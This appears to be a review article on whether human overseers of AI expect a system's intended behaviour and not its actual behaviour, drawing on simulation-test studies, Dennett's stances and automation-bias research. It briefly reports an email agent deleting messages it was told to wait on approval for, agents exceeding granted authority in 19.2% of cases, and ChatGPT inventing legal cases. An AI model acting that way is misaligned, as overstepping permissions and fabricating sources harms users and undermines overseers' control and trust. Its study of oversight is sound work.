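# Do human overseers predict what an AI model should do rather than what it does?

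## What the question means and how it can be tested

Human oversight of AI means making a person responsible for predicting, checking, approving or stopping what an AI system does. The overseer may be a lawyer who reads a chatbot's research before filing it, or an engineer who approves a software agent's commands. Overseers can't check everything with equal care, so they rely on expectations about the system. One error they can make is the correctness assumption, which is predicting that the system will do what it should without evidence that it will do so in the case at hand.

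In 2023, for example, the lawyer Steven Schwartz was representing a man in a New York lawsuit over an alleged injury on an Avianca flight. He used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and several of the cases it produced did not exist. He told the judge that he "did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases" (Fortune, 2023). *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, in ABA Journal, reports that he supposed ChatGPT was finding a case somewhere, and that it might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. He therefore took a difficulty that might have warned him as a sign of how much the tool could search. But he was speaking at a sanctions hearing, where he had reason to present his mistake as an honest misunderstanding rather than carelessness, and he also admitted that he had "failed miserably" at follow-up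 research.

A system's intended behaviour is what it should do, judged by the correct answer or by the aims of its developers or users. Here, the intended behaviour was to list real cases, but the actual behaviour was to produce a list that included invented ones. A divergence is any instance in which intended and actual behaviour differ.

### What an overseer may project onto a system

What a model should do sometimes depends on the facts, as when it is asked whether a court case exists, and sometimes on an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. Even if it had picked exactly the right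 emails, it would have diverged from what it should do, because she had told it to wait for her permission. Yue had some evidence that the agent would behave as it should, since the same workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But she had no such evidence for her real inbox, which was much bigger.

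What a developer intends a model to do can also differ from giving the correct answer. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to decline questions about drug doses. A correct dose exists, but the company wants the chatbot to refuse, and an overseer who expects a refusal is assuming that the chatbot does what the company intended.

The overseer may instead expect the system to do what a person would do. This is easy to confuse with expecting the correct answer, since people often get things right. The two expectations lead to different predictions when a task is hard for people but easy for the system, or the reverse. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that systems able to answer expert-level science questions still struggled with tasks such as counting the objects in an image. An overseer who assumes that such a system finds the same tasks hard as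 people do will expect it to count well and be less sure about the science, while one who makes the correctness assumption will expect success at both.

### Four quantities and a baseline

Suppose a model has to classify a film review as positive or negative. Let *y* be the correct answer, *m* the model's output, *b* the answer the person would give, and *h* the person's prediction of the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most readers would call that negative, so *b* is negative, and if the critic meant to pan the film, *y* is negative too. The model classified it as positive, so *m* is positive. A person who predicted "negative" understood the review but was wrong about the model's output.

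Experiments that ask people for *h* are simulation tests, in which participants see an input and predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They distinguish a forward test, in which people predict the output for a new input, from a counterfactual test, in which people see an input with its output and predict the output for an edited version of that input. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, participants made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's classification after each, and then 20 more without feedback. Their score was the share of the last 20 predictions that matched the AI's classifications.

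A prediction succeeds when *h* = *m*. Write *a* for the model's accuracy, the share of items on which *m* = *y*. If a person predicts the correct answer every time, then *h* = *y* throughout, and the prediction succeeds exactly when *y* = *m*. The person's score is therefore *a*. This is the always-correct baseline, and reaching it takes no knowledge of the model at all, only knowledge of the answers. (A person who does not know the answers can only put *b* in place of *y*, and may score higher or lower than *a*, depending on how often the model happens to agree with them.)

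The baseline also applies to instructions. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which AI agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of cases. Someone who always predicted that the agents would stay within their authority would have been right 80.8% of the time.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and three people predict its answer to each one. Anna always predicts the correct answer, so she is right about 90 of the model's answers. Ben predicts 85 of the 90 correct answers and 6 of the 10 errors, for a total of 91. Carla expects more errors than Ben, and predicts 80 of the correct answers and 8 of the errors, for a total of 88.

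Those scores are nearly equal, and Carla's is the lowest, but she predicts most of the errors and Anna predicts none. Attaching payoffs to the decisions makes this difference clear. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had players of a game decide whether to accept an AI's verdicts on objects passing along an assembly line. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for overriding the AI. The last row of the table applies those payoffs to the example, assuming that each person overrides the model whenever they predict an error.

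| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs predicted, of 90 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Model errors predicted, of 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall score | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Score if half the items were errors | 50% | 77% | 84% |
| Earnings at 4 and 16 cents | $2.00 | $2.76 | $2.88 |

A person beats the baseline only if they foresee more errors than they raise false alarms about correct outputs. If a model is right 99 times in 100, an overseer who foresees the one error but raises two false alarms scores lower than someone who knows nothing about the model and always expects it to be right. As models improve, an overall score therefore becomes a worse measure of whether people can foresee their mistakes.

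Ben and Carla have a mental model of where the system fails, which Anna lacks or does not use. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict it. The error boundary is the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues define it formally as a function that marks each input true or false according to whether the system's output is correct. A person with a poor mental model may expect errors where the system is right or miss errors it makes. In one of Bansal and colleagues' games, the AI erred on every small circle. One player learned to override it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and only later worked out that colour was irrelevant.

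### What a clean test needs

A person's prediction of the model's answer, *h*, can be misread without the person's own answer, *b*. Suppose a person believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and predicts that the model will say "Sydney", but the model says "Canberra". Judging by *h* alone, the person seems to have expected a mistake, when in fact they expected the model to be right and were wrong about the capital. Knowing *b* also shows whether someone who failed to predict an error knew the correct answer.

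*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes in its survey of earlier work that few studies test whether people can predict the true answer instead of the model's. A recent exception is *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classification that scores predicting the model's decision separately from identifying the bird. Some designs cannot test this. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators read a model's explanation, such as "Omnivores can use chopsticks", and predicted its answer to a related question, such as whether pigs can. The instructions told them to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. That makes sense for grading explanations, but it means the study cannot show whether they would have done so without being told.

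Even with *b* in hand, a factual question leaves an ambiguity. A person's own answer is also their best guess at the correct one, so *h* = *b* may mean "it will be right" or "it will think as I do". He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, got round this by using problems with no single correct answer. They asked 300 people to make choices in nine economic problems, for instance how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In their model a person's prediction is

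*h* = *ρb* + (1 − *ρ*)*B* + *rd*

where *B* is the average human choice and *d* is the amount by which the AI's choice differs from it. Someone who predicts the AI accurately has *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0. A low *r* means that predictions stay near the average person, and a high *ρ* means that people project their own tastes. In the token problem participants gave 27 on average and predicted 32, while GPT-4o gave 49. Nobody there can have been projecting the correct answer, since there was none, so a prediction that sits close to human behaviour is weak evidence for the correctness assumption taken alone.

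Asking for *b* first might pull *h* towards it. To check for this, He and colleagues included a prediction problem in which participants had made no choice of their own. Participants' choices in similar problems were still associated with their predictions, so simple copying is an unlikely explanation.

The mix of correct and incorrect outputs in the test also matters. Hase and Bansal's two models were right about 81% and 83% of the time, so on an ordinary sample a person could have scored that well by always predicting the correct answer. They therefore chose items so that correct and incorrect outputs were equally common, which lowers the score for that strategy to 50%. But they also used a screening test to make sure participants understood the balancing. People who know that half the outputs are wrong have good reason to drop any assumption that the model is correct. The design therefore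 measures how well people tell errors from successes once warned, and is a poor guide to what they expect without a warning. To measure those expectations, it would be better to keep the natural proportion of errors and report results for correct and incorrect outputs separately. This would require many more items, since a model that is 90% accurate produces only 50 errors in 500 items.

Before calling Anna's performance a bias, we also need to compare it with the best score a predictor could get from the same inputs. If nothing in the input distinguishes the ten items the model gets wrong, the model is 90% likely to be right on every item, so predicting the correct answer each time is the best strategy and Anna has made no mistake. If the errors all fall on small circles, a well-informed predictor could score 100, and her 90 means she has missed something she could have learned. In *A Decision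 Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) work out such a benchmark for people who receive AI advice. They calculate what a rational decision-maker with the same information would earn, and divide a real person's shortfall into the part that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the part that comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The calculation uses the answer the person gave before seeing the advice, which is another reason to collect *b*.

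A rougher comparison for prediction is to put a language model in the participant's place, as *ConSim* (2025) does. The language model sees examples of another model's outputs and predicts new ones. If it predicts errors that people miss after seeing the same examples, the examples contained enough information to predict those errors. If it does no better than people, the information may still have been there, because a better predictor might have used it. It also helps to ask people how sure they are. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, participants judged whether an image classifier would label each picture correctly and gave their confidence. A participant who answered "correct, 90% sure" every time would never predict an error but would still expect some labels to be wrong.

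Another problem with yes/no tasks is that they can make random guessing look like trust in the model. When the model errs, anyone who fails to predict its answer has predicted the correct one, so someone guessing at random would seem to trust the model on about half its errors. With four options, a random guesser picks the correct answer on only a quarter of the model's errors, while someone who assumes the model is correct, and knows the answers, picks it nearly every time. In a two-answer task, the items the model gets right give some help in telling these two people apart, because a random guesser also mispredicts half of those. They don't help much with a more realistic person, who knows roughly what the model does on easy items and has no idea about the rest.

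### Predicting a system and checking its work

Overseers predict an output before they have seen it, as Yue did when she connected the agent to her real inbox. Checking comes afterward, when the overseer judges whether the output is right, as Schwartz could have done with each citation. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. A reviewer who has no idea how a model behaves can still catch its arithmetic errors by redoing the sums. Someone who has noticed that a classifier labels any review containing the word "funny" as positive can predict its labels well without knowing what the critics meant.

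Two older terms, automation bias and complacency, mainly describe how people check a system's work. Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has so far been reliable. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and attention also plays a central part in automation bias. Either can occur in a person who would say that the system is probably wrong somewhere.

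Most of the evidence on overseers comes from experiments in which people check outputs, some of them wrong, and researchers count how often they accept them. These experiments seldom record *h*, and a reviewer who approves a wrong answer may have expected it to be right, been too busy to check it, or checked it without knowing enough to spot the error.

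## Theories of why overseers would expect correct behaviour

### Predicting from design and from goals

A reviewer might expect a right answer because assuming that something works is an easy way to predict what it will do. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three methods, which he called stances, that a chess player could use to predict a computer opponent's moves. From the physical stance, the player predicts moves from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the player predicts them from what the program and its parts are for, assuming that each part does its job. We use the design stance when we predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin, without looking at the bell.

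A player who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as an agent with information and goals, works out its most rational move, and predicts that it will make that move. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post, quotes Dennett's later summary of the method, in which some practical reasoning will often yield "a decision about what the agent ought to do", and that decision is the prediction.

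A design-stance prediction comes true only if nothing breaks, and an intentional-stance prediction also requires the design to be good. According to Dennett, only the physical stance lets anyone predict a malfunction, but nobody can use it on a chess computer because there are too many physical variables. An overseer of a complicated system is therefore left with two workable methods, both of which assume the system works correctly. Dennett did allow that if someone's behaviour keeps defeating predictions based on reason, an observer who has seen enough of it can drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the observed pattern. An overseer who predicts from a model's typical mistakes is doing much the same.

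The intentional stance leads overseers to expect correct behaviour only if they also believe the system has the right goals. Summer Yue would expect her email agent to wait for her approval if she thought it was trying to follow her instructions, but she might expect it to start deleting emails if she thought it was trying to clear the inbox. Likewise, an overseer who thinks a system has false information can predict a wrong answer by assuming that the system reasons well from that information.

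Dennett also wrote that when such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent lacked some information or wanted something else, and only later question its rationality. Steven Schwartz reasoned similarly when he supposed that ChatGPT was finding cases he could not access.

Which stance an overseer takes probably depends on the system. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, another forum post, argues that the design stance is enough for a hammer or an ordinary program, but not for a language model, because users hold humanlike conversations with it. A pilot who learned an autopilot from its manual may reason from its design, while a chatbot's user may reason about what the chatbot is trying to do. Researchers could test the intentional version by showing two groups the same long record of a shopping assistant's recommendations and telling only one group that developers trained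 the assistant to raise the seller's profits. That group should expect worse recommendations than the other if people predict from goals, but similar ones if they predict from the record.

### The usual mixed with the ideal

Another possibility is that people's idea of normal behaviour already includes some idea of good behaviour. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. Some participants estimated the average amount, others the ideal amount, and others the normal amount. For daily television, answers for the normal amount averaged 3.0 hours, between 2.3 for the ideal and 4.0 for the average. For computer crashes in a month, they averaged 1.6, between 0.5 for the ideal and 4.8 for the average.

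The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. Doctors' lateness was one exception, since participants thought doctors were 17.8 minutes late on average and that 18.5 minutes was normal. Bear and Knobe picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so 14 in 20 is not an estimate of how common the pattern is in general.

An experiment with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", tested whether the ideal changes people's sense of the normal. Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. They then adjusted a picture to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. The "normal" stagnar moved towards the lengths with the best grades, while the "average" one moved slightly the other way. This limits what the finding can explain about oversight. An overseer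 predicting errors needs to know how often they happen, and participants could keep that kind of statistical judgement apart from the ideal when asked for it.

The ideal may matter more when people answer quickly. *What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 400 participants learned how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on an invented hobby called "flubbing", and how healthy each amount was. They then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind. These numbers averaged 60 among participants who had learned that flubbing was healthy and 34 among those who had learned that it was unhealthy, though both groups had seen the same spread of times. Participants then estimated the average time people had spent flubbing. These estimates also differed, at 49 and 41 minutes, but the first number participants gave may have influenced them.

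The researchers compared ways in which frequency and goodness might combine. Multiplying them fitted the answers better than adding them. Apart from a small constant, the chance that a value *x* comes to mind is then proportional to

*f*(*x*) × *g*(*x*)

where *f* is how common the value is and *g* is how good it is. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and an overseer rates a right output as three times as good as a wrong one. The weights are 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for a right output and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for a wrong one, so an error comes to mind first in under 4% of cases instead of 10%. If the model is right only half the time, an error comes to mind first in 25% of cases instead of 50%.

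But people don't always predict the first thing that comes to mind. *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which adults' first thoughts leaned towards the better versions of a fictional tool, while their predictions about a random sample did not. Children aged six to nine leaned towards the better versions in both. Predicting a model's next output is more like predicting a random sample than reporting a first thought, so adults who stop to think should mostly avoid this bias. If the normality account is right, overseers should expect too few errors when they answer in a hurry, and predict more accurately when someone asks them how many of the next 100 outputs will be wrong.

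### Beliefs about machines, and how people test them

Some researchers have proposed that people hold a perfect automation schema, the belief that machines nearly always work. Unlike Dennett's stances, this belief is specific to machines, so a person who holds it would expect less of a human colleague. An experiment could give people the same advice and tell some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person. Only the schema requires people to expect more of the advice when they think it came from a machine.

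Researchers used the perfect automation schema to explain why some people lose so much trust in an automated aid after it makes a mistake. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking about its performance. Participants in two studies completed it and then worked with imperfect aids. The two measures were only weakly related. All-or-none thinking was associated with a larger loss of trust after errors, but high expectations were not. High expectations are the part of the schema that resembles the correctness assumption, so a person can expect a machine to be right without giving up on it when it errs.

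Newer studies contradict the earlier evidence for the schema, according to *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023). *Imperfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Manzey and colleagues) defines an opposite pattern, in which people trust AI less than human experts, and trust in both falls after a failure and recovers in the same way. The comparison is with experts, so people might still trust AI more than an ordinary colleague. Low trust also does not rule out the correctness assumption, because someone who thinks an AI is right 75% of the time may still predict on each task that it will give the right answer.

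The way people test a system could also lead them to expect correct behaviour. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes a positive test strategy, in which people test a belief on cases where they expect it to hold. Its main example is a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and had them propose other triples to find out what it was. Many guessed something like "increasing by 2" and tried triples such as 6, 8, 10, which all fitted because the actual rule was any increasing numbers. Only a triple that broke the guessed rule, such as 2, 4, 7, could have shown them that it was too narrow.

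The player in Bansal and colleagues' game who expected errors only on small red circles was in the same position, because seeing more small red circles would have kept confirming that belief.

It is less obvious that positive tests would make people overconfident. If an overseer believes that a system can handle every kind of email, any email she tries could prove her wrong. Klayman and Ha argue more generally that positive tests are the ones that can expose a belief that is too broad, and they defend positive testing as a good rule of thumb in many realistic conditions. It would produce the correctness assumption only if something else went wrong. The overseer may run too few tests. If a system errs in 1% of cases and the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that 20 tests will reveal none (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Or she may test the system on cases unlike those it will handle later, as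 Yue did with her small test inbox.

If overseers expect correct behaviour because they choose the wrong tests, those who choose their own tests should be more confident, and worse at predicting errors, than those who see the same number of random cases. Naming the failures may also help. In a variant of Wason's task that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenter called triples that fitted the rule "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of answering yes or no. Participants treated MED as a rule of its own, tried examples of it, and solved the task much more often. An overseer could similarly try to describe the inputs that a system gets wrong and then look for more of them.

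### A reasonable bet on a reliable system

Expecting correct behaviour may be the best prediction available to an overseer, although all the accounts so far treat it as a habit that can mislead. On a yes/no question, the right answer is the better prediction whenever the model has a more than 50% chance of giving it, based on everything the overseer can observe. With more possible answers, it can be the best prediction at much lower accuracy. For example, if a model is right only 40% of the time but its errors are spread over many different wrong answers, the right answer is still its most likely output.

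A good prediction does not settle what the overseer should do, however. At the 4-cent gain and 16-cent loss of Bansal and colleagues' game, accepting a verdict beats overriding it, on average, only if

4*q* > 16(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.8

A player who thinks a verdict is 75% likely to be right should therefore predict that it is right and override it anyway. The same reasoning applies to checking. If one citation in 100 is invented, and an invented citation costs a lawyer $5,000, a check that reliably catches invented citations is worth making if it costs less than $50 per citation. A rational lawyer could expect each citation to be real and still look it up. Even if ChatGPT's citations had usually been real, that alone would not justify Schwartz's failure to check them.

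Dennett's view is fairly close to this account. He called the choice of stance pragmatic, and said the intentional stance works when there is reason to think a system is well designed. He also expected people to lower their opinion of a chess computer as its play revealed flaws. People who expect correct behaviour out of habit and people who expect it as a sensible bet will make different predictions only when something distinguishes the system's errors from its successes. Those making the bet will use that information once they have had a fair chance to learn it, while those relying on habit will keep predicting the right answer.

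Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, note that people working with decision aids often score lower than a statistically ideal user would. In their experiments, participants made two-way judgements with an aid that was right 93% of the time, and the researchers compared the results with seven statistical models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own. A low score alone does not show whether people followed the aid when it was wrong or ignored it when it was right, and only the first mistake could come from assuming that the aid is correct.

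### Too busy to check, or unable to

An overseer can miss an error without expecting the output to be right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* combines complacency and automation bias in a single model based on attention. Manual work draws attention away from the automated task, even when the operator knows that the automation sometimes fails.

Divided attention explains missed errors in checking better than it explains wrong answers in a simulation test, where people have no task other than predicting the model's output. To test whether people miss errors because they are distracted or because they assume the output is right, researchers could vary the workload and record what people expect before they see each output. If attention is the cause, removing the other tasks should help people catch errors without changing what they expect. If the assumption is the cause, the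 extra time should help less, since people would see little reason to use it for checking.

The overseer may also not know what is correct. Dennett noted in his chess example that a player who is worse than the computer at finding the best move cannot predict the computer's move by looking for the best one. When checking moves, such a player may mistake a bad move for a good one. On this account, people should miss errors mainly on questions they would get wrong themselves. If they miss just as many on questions they can answer, there must be another explanation.

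Expertise in a subject should therefore make people better at checking a model's answers, but it could make them worse at predicting its errors if they don't know the model well. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. An expert checking the answer will catch the mistake, and a novice who believes the same thing will not. But if they have to predict the answer, the novice will say "Sydney" and be right by accident, while an expert who assumes that the model is correct will say "Canberra" and be wrong. Human projection, or expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard, complicates this, because an expert might then expect a mistake on a question that people often get wrong.

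### Where the accounts disagree

The table lists what each account implies for four conditions. In the second, a visible cue marks the outputs that are likely to be wrong. The expert knows the subject but not necessarily the system, and the warned overseer has heard that the system makes mistakes but not where. Most entries are inferred from the proposed mechanisms, since few of the sources discuss overseeing AI.

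| Account | Errors become frequent | A signal marks likely errors | The overseer is an expert | The overseer has heard a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and intentional stances | Blames missing information first, then expects less | Predicts an error if the signal suggests a fault or another goal | Predicts the right answer more often, so foresees fewer errors | Changes little |
| Normality | Expects more errors, but too few when hurried | Expects marked errors after some thought | Changes little | Still expects too few when hurried |
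| Perfect automation schema | Loses trust, sharply if an all-or-none thinker | May also lose trust in unmarked outputs | Changes little | Expects less before seeing any error |
| Positive test strategy | Finds errors in own tests | Learns the marked kind, perhaps too narrowly | Still tests expected successes | Improves if the warning prompts a search for errors |
| Reasonable bet | Checks more, and stops predicting the right answer once another is likelier | Predicts the marked errors | Checks more cheaply | Changes nothing if the error rate was already known |
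| Attention | Looks more often and catches more | Catches marked errors and misses others | Still misses errors when busy | Gains little under the same workload |
| Lack of skill | Doubts more outputs, but not the right ones | Knows which to doubt, but not the right answer | Catches most errors | Raises more false alarms |

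## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

Simulation tests are the most direct way to find out what people expect of a model, because researchers record every prediction.

### Sixteen examples and a balanced test

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted the outputs of a model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Others predicted the outputs of a model that used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

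In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples that gave the correct label and the model's output. They then put the examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Afterward, they studied the same examples with explanations of the model's outputs and repeated the predictions for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs, first without explanations and then with them.

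Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on income, with both tests pooled. By test, they scored 69.7% on the forward test and 63.1% on the counterfactual test.

Only scores on the forward test are easy to compare with the score a student would get by assuming the model is always correct, because only that test was balanced to lower this baseline to 50%. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that half of them changed the model's output. A student who always expected the output to stay the same would therefore score 50%. Assuming the model is correct gives no definite score on this test, because many edited sentences, such as "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," have no clear correct label.

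On the forward test, then, students scored almost 20 points more than the correctness assumption would have earned. Let *c* be the share of the model's correct outputs that they predicted, and *e* the share of its errors. With equal numbers of each,

(*c* + *e*) / 2 = 0.697, so *c* + *e* = 1.394

Since *c* can't be more than 1, *e* must be at least 0.394, which means the students predicted at least 39% of the model's errors. Someone who always predicted the correct label would have predicted none. The 95% confidence interval for the students' score runs from about 64% to 76%, and even a score of 64% would mean they predicted more than a quarter of the errors.

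This rules out a pure correctness assumption, but not a partial one. The table shows three imaginary students who would all score about 70%.

| Student | Score when the model is right | Score when the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can foresee 39% of the model's errors, and otherwise expects the right answer | 100% | 39% | 70% |
| Knows the model's output on 39% of the items, and guesses the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
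| Ignores the model and gives their own answer, which often contains the same mistakes | 95% | 45% | 70% |

Only the student in the top row makes the correctness assumption, but an overall score does not distinguish the three. Asking students for their own answers would have helped to identify the one who ignores the model, but the experiment did not do so. Such a student is quite plausible in the income task, because a model that predicts that well-educated managers earn more than $50,000 will be wrong about those who earn less, and most people will make the same mistake. The students also knew about the balancing, which may have made them warier than usual.

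Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found few clear improvements in people's predictions. LIME gives each word or feature a weight, Anchor finds a rule under which the output rarely changes, a "decision boundary" method lists edits that would change the output, and a "prototype" method points to a similar known case. The fifth kind combined the other four. Only two improvements were statistically significant: LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, and prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by nearly 10. No method clearly helped on the forward test. The researchers grouped the same data in two ways and made 20 comparisons in all, so about one would be expected to look significant by chance alone.

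An explanation can help people predict a model's output, as it did with the film review containing "pretty much sucks", which the model classified as positive. The edited version kept "funny" and "moment" but replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave the two positive words more weight than "sucks", which suggested that the output would stay the same. Among students who received LIME or prototype explanations, three of six predictions were right before the explanation and five of six after it. But students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not indicate whether they would then predict the model's output correctly.

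### Which mistakes people expect

When a model has only two possible labels, anyone who foresees an error also knows the output, but with a thousand labels a person can be sure that the model is wrong without knowing what it answered. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested whether people could work out which wrong label an image classifier had chosen. They showed online workers pictures that the classifier had mislabelled, gave them the correct label, and told them that an algorithm had mistaken the picture for something else. Workers then picked the classifier's label from five options, four of them random. The correct label was never an option, so the assumption that the model is correct could not affect their choice.

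Some workers also saw visual explanations, which marked the parts of the picture that mattered most to the classifier. In the first experiment, workers were right 81% of the time without these explanations and 73% with them. Most of the workers were in both conditions, so Shen and Huang ran a second experiment with 200 new pictures and separate groups. Workers were again right more often without the explanations (73% against 63%). The table gives the second experiment's results by type of error, leaving out six pictures whose official label may have been wrong.

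| Why the classifier probably erred | Pictures | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It confused things that look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| It looked at only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |

Without explanations, workers were best at predicting confusions between things that look alike, as in the first experiment. They did much worse when the classifier had relied on the surroundings, as when it labelled a picture of a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain". These scores probably overstate how well workers could predict the classifier's output, because random options are easy to rule out. Shen and Huang did not establish why the explanations lowered accuracy. One possibility they suggest is that the methods used to produce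 the explanations work badly on pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) asked ten design students to play the part of a smart kitchen counter that recognises ingredients, and to make up its errors. All ten had used machine learning in a project. The students watched a video of 12 ingredients and, for each one, chose either the right label or one of four errors: a similar ingredient, an unrelated one, a label that came from picking out the wrong part of the scene, or no label at all. They did this twice, aiming first for 50% accuracy and then for 70%.

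The students mostly chose similar ingredients, such as sugar for salt, and hardly ever unrelated ones. One said it would feel "weird" for the system to recognise nothing when the student knew what the ingredient was. They also assumed that ingredients they found hard to recognise would be hard for the system. They gave coconut oil a wrong label 17 times out of 20 (85%), compared with about 32% for the other ingredients, and one student explained this by saying they had never used it. Students thought eggs and carrots would be easy for a machine because of their distinctive shapes, and did not consider that both come in many forms. They also gave their wrong labels lower confidence scores than their right ones, although a real model can give equally high scores when it is wrong.

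The students may also have been drawn towards correct answers. When the target accuracy was 50%, they averaged 59%, even though the screen showed their running score, and Jansen and Colombo noticed that they hesitated to make errors at first. But in the second round they came within two points of the 70% target. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only ten students and no real model to compare them with.

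When people expect an error, they seem to expect one that a person might make. This is closer to human projection than to the correctness assumption, but it can leave an overseer just as unprepared for errors that a person wouldn't make. For example, a lawyer who expects a chatbot to confuse two similar cases might never think to check whether a cited case exists.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

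A person can predict a model well and still fail to notice that it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied features of an apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed amounts and added up the results. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model prices, but the model used either two features or eight, and participants either could or could not see its formula.

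In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would give, saw its actual price, and then made their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. The simulation error is |*h* − *m*|, where *h* is the guess and *m* is the model's price. It was lowest among people who could see the formula of the two-feature model and highest among those who could see the eight-feature formula, so seeing the formula helped only when it was short.

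The last two apartments had odd layouts, with one bedroom and two bathrooms in one and one bedroom and three bathrooms in the other, which the researchers had invented. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prices for both were too high. Participants who had the model's help gave higher estimates for these apartments than participants without it. For the three-bathroom apartment, those who could see the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same pattern.

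Although the participants trusted the model too much where it failed, they did not simply believe that it was right. On ordinary apartments, where it worked well, they trusted it too little and moved away from its price, even though copying it would have given them better estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the unusual layouts. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's errors better than their counterparts had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out unusual layouts, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

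The attention account predicts this result because the note made people look at something they had missed. The reasonable-bet account also predicts it, because a note that an apartment is unusual is a reason to doubt the model's price. Asking people to reread the features, without hinting that any were odd, would help separate the two explanations. Under either one, a company that tests only how well its reviewers predict a system will not learn whether they would catch its errors.

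### Predicting a language model

Unlike an apartment-pricing formula, a language model can produce a fluent explanation of its answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict the answers of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The 28 participants saw a yes/no question, a "robot's" answer to it, and a follow-up question. The instructions told them to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up and not to give their own. In a second round, participants also saw the robot's explanation of its first answer.

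Explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, since the explanations always came in the second round. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive explanation that did not determine the robot's next answer.

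The type of follow-up question made a much bigger difference. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed the strength of a word, such as from "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. For example, a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin might be changed to ask what would happen if France had a president instead.

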